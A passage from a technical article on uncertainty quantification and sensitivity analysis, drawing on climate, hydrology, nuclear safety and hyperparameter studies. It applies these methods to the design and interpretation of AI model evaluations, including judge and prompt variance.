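### Internal variability, models and scenarios

Climate projections also differ because research groups build different simulators and future emissions are unknown. In 2009 Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the variance of temperature projections into three parts. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's projection under each emissions scenario. They used the fluctuations around these curves to measure internal variability, which would occur even if emissions never changed. They measured model uncertainty by the spread between models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty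 by the spread between the scenario averages. Internal variability matters most in projections for small regions and the next few years, while scenario uncertainty dominates in projections of global temperature by the end of the century.

An AI evaluation has similar sources of uncertainty:

| Climate projection | AI evaluation | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | Replicate noise | Average more runs |
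| Differences between climate models | Differences between evaluation set-ups meant to measure the same ability | Compare the set-ups and agree on a standard |
| Emissions scenario | The conditions in which people will use the AI model | Report a score for each condition |

In this comparison, the AI model under test corresponds to the Earth, and the evaluation set-up corresponds to the climate model.

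Suppose two evaluators use different scaffolds, and customers may give the model either short or long tasks. The average scores are:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Scaffold 2 | 76 | 48 |

If replicate noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and all four combinations are equally likely, the total variance is

Var(Y) = 9 + 5 + 144 = 158

Replicate noise contributes a variance of 3² = 9. The variance between scaffolds is 9 for short tasks and 1 for long ones, an average of 5. Short tasks average 73 and long ones 49, a variance of 144. Task length accounts for 91% of the total variance, and even unlimited repeats would remove only 6%. The scaffold's contribution of 5 is 1 from its own effect plus 4 from its interaction with task length, since scaffold 2 is better for short tasks and worse for long ones. The Hawkins and Sutton method includes this interaction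 in model uncertainty, so an evaluator who wants to recommend a scaffold has to look at the separate scores for short and long tasks.

In *Application of Uncertainty Quantification, Benchmarking, and Model Diagnostic Tools*, Ye (2023) similarly divided the variance of maize yield projections among its sources. The yield model's parameters contributed more than the climate projections it used, so better climate projections alone would have left most of the uncertainty in place.

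### River flow in the Jinghe basin

The Jinghe River drains 44,000 square kilometres of China's Loess Plateau. In a 2025 preprint, *Identifying Dominant Parameters Across Space and Time at Multiple Scales*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues simulated the river with SWAT, the Soil and Water Assessment Tool. They wanted to know which parameters determine how well the simulated flow matches 15 years of monthly measurements at a gauge near the river's end. Their measure of fit has the same form as Q², with the measured flow in place of the held-out scores.

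The study began with Morris screening of 33 parameters, using 500 paths and 17,000 runs of about ten seconds each. It kept five parameters, which control surface runoff, the rain that leaves catch, evaporation from the soil, leakage from stream channels and the loss of water to deep aquifers.

They then let these parameters vary from place to place. The model had 195 inputs with separate values for each of 39 subbasins, and 2,559 with separate values for 630 smaller areas of land. A two-matrix design for the finer version would have needed almost 84 million runs, or about 26 years of computing at ten seconds a run. Instead, they did 200,000 runs and trained a neural network on 160,000 of them. The network explained 99.8% of the variance in flow on the other 40,000, then predicted the flow for all 84 million runs in eight minutes.

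Two subbasins near the gauge had the most influence. The three subbasins downstream of the gauge had total indices near zero, as expected, because their water never reaches it. The runoff parameter mattered most in wet months, while the parameters for evaporation and deep losses became more important in dry months.

Yang and colleagues recommend that modellers adjust the parameters of the most influential areas first. They did not calibrate the model, so there is no evidence yet that this advice improves predictions. Their measure of fit, as they acknowledge, gives the most weight to high flows, so the first screening could have excluded a parameter that matters only in droughts.

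Calibration is also difficult because different parameter values can fit the same measurements equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality. Suppose one version of a simple model assumes that half of the rainfall runs into streams and that 40% of this water reaches the gauge without leaking away. Another version assumes that 40% runs into streams and half of that reaches the gauge. Both predict a flow of 20% of the rainfall, so measurements at the gauge cannot distinguish them. If engineers seal the channels to stop the leaks, the first version predicts a flow of 50% of the rainfall and the second predicts 40%.

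Regayre and colleagues met the same problem with aerosols, because higher emissions and faster removal can offset each other. When parameters offset each other, sensitivity analysis can show that both matter, but not what their values are. Evaluation settings can offset each other too, so a strict judge and a helpful prompt can give the same score as a lenient judge and a terse prompt. Even if Epoch AI had found settings that reproduced Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this would not have proved that Anthropic used them.

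### Reactor safety and the worst of 59 runs

To show that a reactor is safe, engineers simulate accidents such as a loss of cooling water. US rules require the metal cladding around the fuel to stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) in these simulations. Engineers originally relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In the alternative, called best estimate plus uncertainty, they simulate the accident as realistically as possible and state how uncertain the result is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) dates this approach to the late 1980s and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted it.

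Programs that simulate the flow of heat and water can have up to 75 parameters, according to Smith's lecture slides, *Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis*. Engineers can still bound the temperature with only 59 runs, using a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s.

Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible outcomes stay below. Each randomly drawn run has a 95% chance of staying below T, so the chance that all n runs do so is 0.95ⁿ. In every other case, the hottest run is at or above T and therefore bounds at least 95% of outcomes. For 95% confidence, n must satisfy

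1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With 58 runs the left side is 0.949, and with 59 it is 0.951. If the hottest of 59 runs reaches 1,100 °C, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are no hotter than that. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, and the rule needs no surrogate or assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, it does not show which parameters cause the high temperatures, so it is a form of uncertainty analysis rather than sensitivity analysis.

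An AI evaluator could draw 59 configurations at random from a stated distribution and run each one once. If the lowest score is 62%, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs drawn from that distribution would score 62% or more. This bound accounts for replicate noise, because each of the 59 scores includes its own. If every run uses the same items, the bound applies only to those items. Using the lowest and highest scores to bound 95% of runs from both sides takes 93 runs. At the earlier illustrative price of $100 a run, 59 runs would cost $5,900, less than any of the designs for ten settings.

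The draws have to be random and independent, and the evaluator has to count every result. If agents crash in three of the 59 runs and the evaluator leaves those runs out, the bound no longer covers crashes. As with Sobol indices, the result also depends on the stated distribution of settings.

The rule also often misses rare failures. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one run in 200, there is a 74% chance that none of the 59 runs will show it. With no failures in 59 runs, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. To claim a rate below one in a thousand, they would need 2,995 runs without a failure.

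Regulators have applied the same reasoning to nuclear waste. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores waste from weapons production in underground salt beds. The US Environmental Protection Agency limited the plant's radioactive releases over 10,000 years. The agency's certification rules also required enough simulations for the highest result to exceed the 99th percentile with at least 0.95 probability. Replacing 0.95ⁿ with 0.99ⁿ in the formula gives 299 runs. For the 1996 application, the analysts varied 57 uncertain parameters in three Latin hypercube samples of 100 runs each, although the formula is exact only for simple random samples. They also ranked the parameters by importance, but the agency's 1998 decision to certify the site depended on whether the releases stayed within the limits.

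### Where the input ranges come from

A bound from 59 runs is no more reliable than the input distributions. Nuclear engineers have usually taken these from what Wu and colleagues call "expert opinion" or "user self-evaluation". In the last decade, more engineers have estimated the distributions by looking for input values that make the simulator's output match experimental measurements.

Smith describes one such case, involving a reactor simulator called CTF that has a parameter for how much turbulence mixes water between neighbouring channels. Analysts estimated the parameter from 21 laboratory tests, each with 36 measured temperatures, and from the results of a more detailed simulator. This needed at least 18,750 runs of CTF, which would have taken 65 days at five minutes each, so they replaced CTF with a Gaussian process fitted to 1,000 runs. It predicted the temperatures in 300 further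 runs to within 1.8%. The average estimate of the parameter rose from 0.0028 to 0.004, and its uncertainty fell. The Gaussian process made the calculation practical, but the new information came from the tests and the more detailed simulator.

Parameter ranges also leave out other sources of error. Wu and colleagues list measurement error, numerical approximation, missing physics and the error of any surrogate model, and warn that ignoring any of them biases both the prediction and its stated uncertainty. Someone evaluating an AI model may vary the prompt, judge and temperature across 59 runs and still miss that the grading script rejects correct answers in every run.

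### Published models without a proper analysis

The aerosol and Jinghe studies are not typical. In their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the space of inputs properly. A common reason is that researchers change one input at a time, a method that Razavi and colleagues consider appropriate only in very specific circumstances.

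A later study suggests that many modellers skip the analysis altogether. *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence with water modeling surpassing it* (Puy, Bacon and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,942 papers that use water models. Only 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords. The researchers read those in full and found that 30% included a technical sensitivity analysis in the main text. They conclude that about 90% of all the papers may have reported numbers without a rigorous analysis of uncertainty and sensitivity.

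Even the papers with a sensitivity analysis covered a median of only seven inputs, although large water models can have 30 or 44 parameters. Modellers tended to use global methods when they fitted a model to measurements, but mostly changed one input at a time when they studied the uncertainty of its output, where global methods matter more to anyone who relies on that output.

The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers did not read the full text of the other 1,964 papers, and some may include an analysis that their abstracts don't mention. Saltelli and Puy also develop and promote global methods, so they apply a demanding standard. But the true figure would have to be far lower to change the conclusion that most water modellers publish results without these methods and journals accept those results.

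### Credibility from forecasts and rules

Puy and colleagues say that water modellers support their claims with even more numbers than researchers in thermodynamics do, and they doubt that the precision is justified. They have more confidence in weather models. Over a few days the atmosphere behaves almost like a closed system, so forecasters can measure their errors effectively, and they have a record of successful predictions. Forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, but climate scientists will never be able to compare an estimate of aerosol forcing since 1750 with a direct measurement.

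AI evaluators can check their results against what happens in use, much as weather forecasters can. If a model completes 75% of the tasks in a benchmark, a company can deploy it and measure what share of similar tasks it completes for customers. Sensitivity analysis can show what to record for this comparison. For example, if the token budget has a large total index, the company should log the budget for every customer task. Otherwise it can't tell whether a gap between the two success rates comes from the budget or from the tasks.

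For the nuclear site in New Mexico, the Environmental Protection Agency set the release limits and the required confidence before it received the application, so the applicant could not adjust them to suit its results. Neither measurement nor sensitivity analysis provides this protection. An evaluator who chooses the range of prompts and the pass mark after seeing the scores can make almost any model pass, however many runs the analysis includes.

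## Experiments on machine-learning training

Machine-learning researchers have applied sensitivity analysis mostly to training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model), the batch size (the number of examples per step) and the network's architecture. A run in these studies consists of training a model with one configuration and measuring its accuracy or error, usually on validation data held out from training.

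### Functional ANOVA with a random forest

Developers often tune hyperparameters with software that tries many configurations and returns the best one. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, showed how to calculate variance shares from the log of all the runs:

1. Fit a random forest to the log. Each tree divides the space of hyperparameters into boxes and predicts one constant result for each box.
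2. Pick a value of one hyperparameter and find the boxes that contain it. Average their predictions, weighting each box by the fraction of the other hyperparameters' space that it covers. The result is a conditional mean.
3. Repeat this for every value and calculate the variance of the conditional means. Do the same for pairs, after subtracting the effects of the single hyperparameters.
4. Divide each variance by the total variance of the tree's predictions.
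5. Average the shares over all the trees.

Suppose a tree has three boxes. Dropout, one of the two hyperparameters, switches off random parts of a network during training.

| Box | Share of the space | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 20% | 10 |
| Low learning rate, dropout on | 40% | 92 |
| Low learning rate, dropout off | 40% | 88 |

The mean is 74 and the variance is about 1,027. The conditional means for the learning rate are 10 and 90, with a variance of 1,024, so the learning rate explains 99.7% of the total. The conditional means for dropout are 75.6 and 72.4, so dropout explains about 0.2%.

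Hutter and colleagues preferred random forests to Gaussian processes because forests had worked better with categorical and conditional hyperparameters. To handle logs in which each run covers only one split of the data, they used one forest to predict the result of every configuration on every split, then trained a second forest on each configuration's average prediction across splits. An evaluator whose runs used different items could do the same with items in place of splits.

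Their experiments included software with up to 768 hyperparameters, a few of which accounted for most of the variation. The method has since become a standard tool in automated machine learning, according to Baba and colleagues. Its weak point is the log, because tuning software concentrates on promising configurations while Step 2 gives equal weight to all parts of the space. The forest may therefore have to predict results in large regions from very few runs.

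### One analysis for each of 100 datasets

A ranking of hyperparameters from one dataset might not apply to another, so van Rijn and Hutter (2018, *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*) repeated the analysis on 100 datasets, using 250,195 runs that took 3,184 days of processor time. For each of the three types of classifier they studied, the same few hyperparameters usually ranked highest across datasets.

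For support vector machines, the most important settings were gamma, which controls how far the influence of each training example reaches, and the complexity constant, which sets the balance between a simple model and a close fit. In one version of the classifier, the interaction between the two mattered more than the complexity constant alone. For AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the depth of the trees mattered most, and varying their number between 50 and 500 had little effect. For random forests, the minimum number of examples in a leaf and the share of features considered at each split were generally the most important, but on six datasets the choice of whether to resample the training data ranked first.

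The researchers also tested whether hyperparameters with larger variance shares mattered more in practice. They fixed one hyperparameter at a time to each of a range of values, tuned the others by random search and averaged the results. As expected, performance fell most when they fixed the hyperparameters with the largest shares. But a large share doesn't always mean that developers need to tune a hyperparameter. If the same value is best on nearly every dataset, they can use it as the default. Small minimum leaf sizes, for example, usually worked well.

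### When a few bad configurations dominate the variance

In the three-box example, the learning rate explains almost all of the variance because a fifth of the space produces useless models. If the developer rules out high learning rates, the variance falls from 1,027 to 4, and dropout explains all of the remaining variance.

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used networks small enough to train with all 62,208 combinations of nine hyperparameters, four times each, on four datasets. They could therefore calculate each hyperparameter's share of the variance in error directly, without using a random forest. The learning rate had the largest individual share, but all the individual shares were very small. A few combinations produced errors far above the average, so most of the variance came from complex interactions between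 hyperparameters.

When they analysed only the best 10% or 1% of configurations, other hyperparameters became important. Near the very best configuration on one dataset, doubling the learning rate raised the error by less than 1%, while changing the activation function in the first layer raised it by 40%. (The activation function determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input.)

Selecting configurations by their results can make independent settings correlated. If large batches need high learning rates, few of the best runs will combine large batches with low rates, and the variance shares will no longer add up properly. An evaluator who knows which values cause failures should remove those values and analyse all the remaining combinations.

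More recent studies suggest that variance over the whole space is a poor guide for finding the best model. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compares functional ANOVA with two other measures, including PED-ANOVA, which focuses on the best results. The measures agreed poorly on most of the seven tasks from the video game Doom. Even on one task where they agreed on the ranking, a hyperparameter had an importance of 0.33 by functional ANOVA and 0.16 by PED-ANOVA.

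*HyperSHAP* (2025) compares functional ANOVA with Shapley values by using each to choose the two most important hyperparameters, then tuning only those two. The Shapley choices led to better models, especially when the Shapley values measured the gain from tuning. Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, object that functional ANOVA does not show whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter. That is true of the variance share, but the conditional means from step 2 do show it. They also say that the method assumes an additive model, which is wrong if they mean a model without interactions.

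### Morris and Sobol on evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms search for a good solution by repeatedly altering a population of candidates and keeping the better ones. In *Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters*, Ojha, Timmis and Nicosia (2022) analysed four of these algorithms with Sobol indices and two versions of Morris screening. They tested the two single-objective algorithms, differential evolution and CMA-ES, on 33 problems. For these two, Morris screening used 50 paths, or 300 to 400 configurations, and the Sobol analysis used 100 rows per matrix, or 700 to 900 configurations. They ran each configuration at least ten times to reduce noise.

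In differential evolution, the method for creating new candidates was by far the most important hyperparameter under all three analyses. In CMA-ES, population size ranked first overall, but the initial step size ranked third under ordinary Morris screening and the Sobol analysis, and last under the version of Morris screening designed to cover the space more evenly. Both Morris versions estimate the same effects, so either 50 paths were too few or the two samples covered the ranges differently.

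The researchers call their samples sufficiently large, but this is doubtful for the Sobol indices. They used only 30 rows per matrix for the two multi-objective algorithms, whereas the hydrological studies described earlier needed thousands for stable values. They also rescaled the indices to lie between 0 and 1, so the results rank the hyperparameters but don't show how much of the variance each one explains. An evaluator could trust the top rank in differential evolution, where all three analyses agree, more than the order of the minor hyperparameters.

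### HSIC and conditional hyperparameters

One hyperparameter in that study, the crossover probability, has an effect only with one of the two crossover methods. In *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022) looked for a measure that could handle such hyperparameters with fewer runs than Sobol indices need. One of their test problems had 14 hyperparameters, so a two-matrix design would have needed 16 times as many runs as a single sample. With 1,000 rows per matrix, that would have meant training 16,000 networks.

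They chose the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which works with one ordinary random sample. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two values are. Theirs was exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), where h controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The squared distance between two distributions P and Q is then

γ²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

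where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. HSIC is this distance between the joint distribution of a hyperparameter and the output, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Novello and colleagues set z to 1 for the best 10% of networks and to 0 for the others, which gives

HSIC(Xᵢ, z) = P(z = 1)² γ²(distribution of Xᵢ when z = 1, distribution of Xᵢ)

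Suppose half of all networks use activation function A and half use B, but 90% of the best networks use A. For simplicity, let the kernel be 1 for two networks with the same function and 0 otherwise. Two of the best networks match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two networks from the whole sample match with probability 0.5, as do one of the best networks and one from the whole sample. So γ² = 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, and HSIC is 0.1² × 0.32 = 0.0032. The factor of 0.1² is the same for every hyperparameter, so it does not affect the ranking.

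The researchers rescaled each hyperparameter to be uniform between 0 and 1 before comparing them, which prevents the choice of scale from changing the ranking. For categorical hyperparameters, they gave each category its own interval. Their kernel treats categories in neighbouring intervals as similar, so with three or more categories, the order in which the analyst lists them can affect the result. An evaluator comparing judges could avoid this with the simpler kernel from the example.

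To judge a conditional hyperparameter such as the dropout rate, the researchers kept only the networks that used dropout, recalculated HSIC for all the hyperparameters in this group, and compared the values. They tested this on an artificial function in which one input was active in only a tenth of the runs. Giving that input meaningless values in the other runs made it look negligible. Within the group where it was active, they correctly found it to be as important as another key input. The drawback is that groups shrink quickly as conditions are added. Requiring two independent switches to be on, when each is on half the time, leaves only a quarter of the sample, so the researchers avoided such groups.

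They trained 1,000 networks on each of three problems. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the activation function and the optimizer (the rule for updating the network's weights) were among the most important hyperparameters. Depth and width mattered less. A network with four layers of 340 units reached 98.70% accuracy, compared with 98.82% for the best networks, which had ten much wider layers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they also calculated HSIC with z set to 1 for the worst 10% of networks. Here the activation function mattered most. Most of the worst networks used the sigmoid function and none of the best did, so a developer could drop it. Analysing the best and worst runs separately prevents failures from hiding the differences between good configurations.

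The argument about the number of runs is only partly convincing. An ordinary sample can also give first-order Sobol indices. HSIC also does not replace total indices, because it can be zero for a hyperparameter that matters only in combination with another. Novello and colleagues therefore calculate HSIC for pairs of hyperparameters. In the problem with 14 hyperparameters, the number of units per layer ranked 13th by itself but had a noticeable effect in combination with batch size.

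### Testing claims about optimizers and batch size

In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), Bell, Kampman and colleagues used sensitivity analysis to examine conflicting claims in published research. They defined a range for each choice that researchers might reasonably make, ran an initial set of configurations and fitted a Gaussian process model to the results. They then repeatedly added the runs that would most reduce the model's uncertainty over the whole space of choices.

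Tuning software concentrates on the best results, which can be misleading. In a small example with two hyperparameters of a support vector machine, an optimizing search seemed to find a single good region. An exploratory search with the same number of runs showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where many pairs of values worked equally well.

Bell and colleagues' first case study concerned Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Wilson and colleagues had reported that a simpler method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, gave better results. Later researchers found that SGD's advantage disappeared if they also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people leave at its default value. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, varying epsilon and the learning rate over 96 configurations, and measured the difference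 in test accuracy between the two optimizers.

SGD performed better than Adam over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam performed better below about 0.001 and at the highest rates, although the surrogate was less certain there. A claim that one optimizer is better thus depends on the learning rate. The learning rate had a first-order index of 0.990, while epsilon had a total index of only 0.008. Epsilon's low index does not refute the earlier finding about it, because a hyperparameter can explain little variance over a wide range and still improve the best result. Bell and colleagues accept that a more extensive search might find a modest gain. They gave both optimizers the same learning rate in each comparison, whereas a developer would normally tune it separately for each.

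The second case study tested whether large batches make models worse on new data by varying the learning rate, the batch size (from 16 to 8,192), the architecture and the dataset. Test accuracy stayed about the same when the learning rate rose along with the batch size, and fell when either was too large relative to the other. This would explain why researchers who changed only the batch size saw accuracy decline.

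| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.11 |
| Batch size | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.11 |

The gap between the two columns suggests an interaction, but the uncertainties are large. Bell and colleagues also compared a surrogate that allowed an interaction with one that did not. The data were only 1.7 times as probable under the surrogate that allowed it, which is weak evidence for an interaction. The pattern in the predicted accuracies is more persuasive because it appeared for all three architectures on two of the three datasets.

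On the third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, no model scored above 1% on the test. Bell and colleagues mainly attribute the first-order index of 0.83 for the choice of dataset to this failure, so bad results dominated the variance here too. They excluded 124 of the 224 runs because training failed or did not reach 99% accuracy on the training data. The conclusions therefore apply only to models that fit their training data almost perfectly.

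The whole project took 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775. It ran each configuration once and assumed the same amount of noise across all configurations. The effects of researchers' choices may also be too irregular for a surrogate model to capture. Bell and colleagues recognise that the ranges are themselves a choice, but argue that stating a range is more principled than picking a single point and makes the analysis easier for others to criticise and extend.

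### Recent studies of larger models

Training a large language model takes far more computation, so researchers usually study smaller versions. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, did about 1,000 training runs on models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. They had a limited amount of Arabic text and wanted to know whether to tune the hyperparameters or add English text. For the largest model, adding English improved the loss, a measure of prediction error, on Arabic validation text by 12.9%, while tuning the learning rate and weight decay improved it by 3.1%. (Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero to limit overfitting.)

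How important tuning seemed depended on the output measured. Once the training data included English, tuning improved validation loss by less than 1% at every model size. But it raised the largest model's accuracy on Arabic science questions by 3.7 percentage points when the researchers used validation loss to choose which version to test. They also divided the variance in validation loss over a grid of 175 combinations of three choices at each size. With only one run per combination, this analysis cannot separate noise from the interaction of all three choices.

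*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that weight decay had almost no importance in its experiments, and attributes this to the models' small size. The range of values tested may also have contributed, since the base grid only went up to 0.01, while Jeha and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 3.

Variance shares can also be misleading when the set of runs is unbalanced. *This is SParTA* (2026) calculates them from 30 versions of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) built for particle physics. One hyperparameter's share vanished when the researchers restricted the analysis to a balanced part of the grid, where each value of a hyperparameter appeared equally often with each value of the others.

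*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) uses functional ANOVA to study the misleading gain in scores when developers choose hyperparameters by their test results. No single hyperparameter dominated on any of five benchmarks. The random seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the importance assigned to single hyperparameters, so the gain did not come only from picking a lucky seed. The seed's share of the total variance was smaller. On the benchmark with the 28% figure, its first-order index was 0.129, and all the first-order indices summed to less than 0.5. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score could get a similar misleading gain.

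### Explaining a prediction

Researchers have also used Sobol indices to explain what image classifiers do. In 2021 Fel and colleagues covered random parts of an image and calculated how much each region contributed to the variance in the classifier's output. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) applies the indices to individual artificial neurons to see which changes to an image affect them.

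These studies use the same mathematics for a different purpose. A classifier that labels a photograph as a dog should be sensitive to the region that contains the dog. It is a problem if a benchmark score is equally sensitive to the wording of the instructions, which the evaluator does not want to measure. An explanation also concerns one image, whereas a benchmark score combines many items, so a setting can change many answers without changing the score if the gains offset the losses.

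### From training a model to evaluating it

Functional ANOVA needs only a list of configurations and results, so an evaluator can use the same software on evaluation scores. When the output is the difference between two AI models' scores, using the same scaffold for both raises a problem similar to using the same learning rate for Adam and SGD. The models may work best with different scaffolds, so testing both with the same one measures something different from testing each with its own best scaffold.

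Developers can discard disastrous configurations because they will never release the resulting models, but evaluators have to count some failures. An agent's crash belongs in the score if it was caused by a tool that customers will also use, while a zero given because the grading software could not read a correct answer does not measure the model's ability. Evaluators should decide which failures count before calculating the indices, and report the variance with and without the failures that don't.

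Van Rijn and Hutter's check also needs to change for evaluations. They were able to test their rankings by tuning because tuning aims for a better model, but a higher score does not make an evaluation better. An evaluator could instead fix the top-ranked setting at each of its values, run new configurations, and see whether the average variance falls by the share that the first-order index predicts.

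The hyperparameter rankings do not apply to evaluation settings. The importance of the learning rate does not indicate how much the prompt or the judge matters, because the learning rate affects what a model learns, whereas the prompt and the judge leave its weights unchanged. Even the finding that a few hyperparameters explain most of the variance is only a weak reason to expect the same of evaluation settings. Most of these studies also treat the test data as fixed, so their rankings do not measure how much a score would change with different test items.

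## Experiments that vary the settings of language-model evaluations

To find out how much the prompt or the judge affects the results, an evaluator has to vary them in the evaluation itself. Researchers who do this mostly use crossed designs, in which every prompt is combined with every item and every judge. They tend to report variance components from a mixed-effects model instead of Sobol indices. The two measures are closely related but equal only under certain conditions.

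### When a variance component equals a Sobol term

A mixed-effects model writes each score as a sum of effects. For item i, prompt v and judge j,

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + λⱼ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (αλ)ᵢⱼ + (φλ)ᵥⱼ + residual

Here μ is the overall mean, the next three terms are the effects of the item, the prompt and the judge, and the terms in brackets are interactions. An effect is random if the analyst treats the tested values as a sample from a larger population, such as all the ways of wording an instruction. It is fixed if the analyst cares only about the values tested. The variance of a random effect across that population is called its variance component.

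These are the same terms as in the Sobol decomposition. Suppose the analyst draws items, prompts and judges independently from the distributions that a Sobol analysis would use. The component for prompts then equals Var(E[Y | prompt]), and dividing it by the variance of Y gives the prompt's first-order index. Adding up every component that involves the prompt and dividing by the same variance gives the total index, provided the statistical model includes every interaction. Most of these models include only pairwise interactions, so interactions among three or more factors remain in the residual with the replicate noise.

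Sobol shares and variance components can differ greatly when each setting has only a few values. In the four-score example, the Sobol shares were 0.32 for the prompt, 0.50 for the tools and 0.18 for the interaction. A random-effects model treats the two prompts and the two tool settings as samples from larger populations. The standard formulas then give variance components of 14, 32 and 36, or shares of 0.17, 0.39 and 0.44. Both calculations are correct, but the Sobol shares describe the four configurations in the table, while the variance components are estimates for configurations that nobody has run. An estimate from two prompts is very imprecise. With dozens of prompts and tool settings, the two methods would nearly agree.

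A logistic mixed-effects model suits pass-or-fail items, but its variance components are on the log-odds scale, so they are not shares of the variance in the score.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers use variance components to estimate how much a student's result depends on the particular questions and graders. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out this approach, called generalizability theory, in a 1972 book. The analyst first runs a crossed experiment to estimate the components (a G-study), then uses them to predict how precise other designs would be (a D-study).

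For an average over N items, V prompts and M judges, the prediction has the form

Var(average) = σ²ᵢₜₑₘ/N + σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ/V + σ²ⱼᵤ₉ₑ/M + (interactions, each divided by the product of its counts)

More items reduce the first term but leave the second and third unchanged. Suppose the variance between items is 300, the variance between judges is 3, and there are no other sources of variance. The judge then accounts for 1% of the variance of a single rating. In an average over 100 items with one judge, items and judge each contribute 3, so the judge's share is 50%. With 1,000 items it rises to 91%, although the variance between judges is still 3. A percentage from a D-study therefore depends on the design and should not be read as a Sobol index of a single rating.

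### Judges, prompts and items

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this theory to several language-model evaluations. One is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Four models answered 36 prompts, which gave 141 usable prompt-response pairs. Three judge models rated each pair as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the judging instructions. They rated 94% as safe, so most of the variation came from a few borderline responses.

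For comparison, Messing also analysed 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MMLU needs no judge because it has an answer key, so the only models in this analysis are the three being tested. The shares below are fractions of the variance of the average score.

| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20.8% (within hazard categories) | 79.9% |
| Judge | 43.8% | No judge |
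| Item and judge together | 16.7% | No judge |
| Prompt and judge together | 12.4% | No judge |
| Model taking the test | Included in the items | 6.7% |
| Item and model together | Included in the items | 10.5% |
| Prompt | Under 0.5% (wording alone) | 2.7% (all prompt terms) |

On AILuminate, the terms that involve the judge add up to 73%. Leaving out any one of the three judges gave totals between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge explains the result. Prompt wording had almost no effect on average, but its interaction with the judge accounts for 12.4%, so the same rewording must have made some judges stricter and others more lenient. It would therefore be a mistake to fix the wording because its individual share is small. Total indices prevent this mistake by including interactions.

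The D-study compared 360 possible designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. An evaluator with a fixed budget could use fewer items and more judges, but this would cut the standard error by only 9%.

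The MMLU result depends on the exclusion of one prompt. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts included in the analysis. Messing excluded a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the answer format. Many responses to it reached the length limit before giving an answer. If the analysis had included this prompt and counted the unfinished responses as wrong, prompt choice would have accounted for 70% of the variation instead of 2.7%. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how much ordinary rewording matters. But an evaluator who reads only the 2.7% figure might conclude that prompts need no checking, when one missing instruction can outweigh every other source of variation.

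Messing also tested whether the predictions help an evaluator allocate a fixed budget. On MMLU, repeating each item three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the D-study's allocation, which adds items first and then prompts. Asking each item once worked well until the items ran out. After that, only adding prompts reduced the error, eventually halving it.

### More data and worse intervals

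If an evaluator uses one judge and one prompt, adding test items narrows the confidence interval around the model's average score with that judge and prompt. The interval is misleading if readers take it to describe the model's performance under other reasonable judges and prompts.

Messing tested how the choice of judge model and prompt affects results, using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Three judge models scored each comparison under five prompts, and the intervals were meant to capture the average over all 15 combinations. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination contained that average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. When the judges used a five-point scale, averaging over the judges and prompts raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

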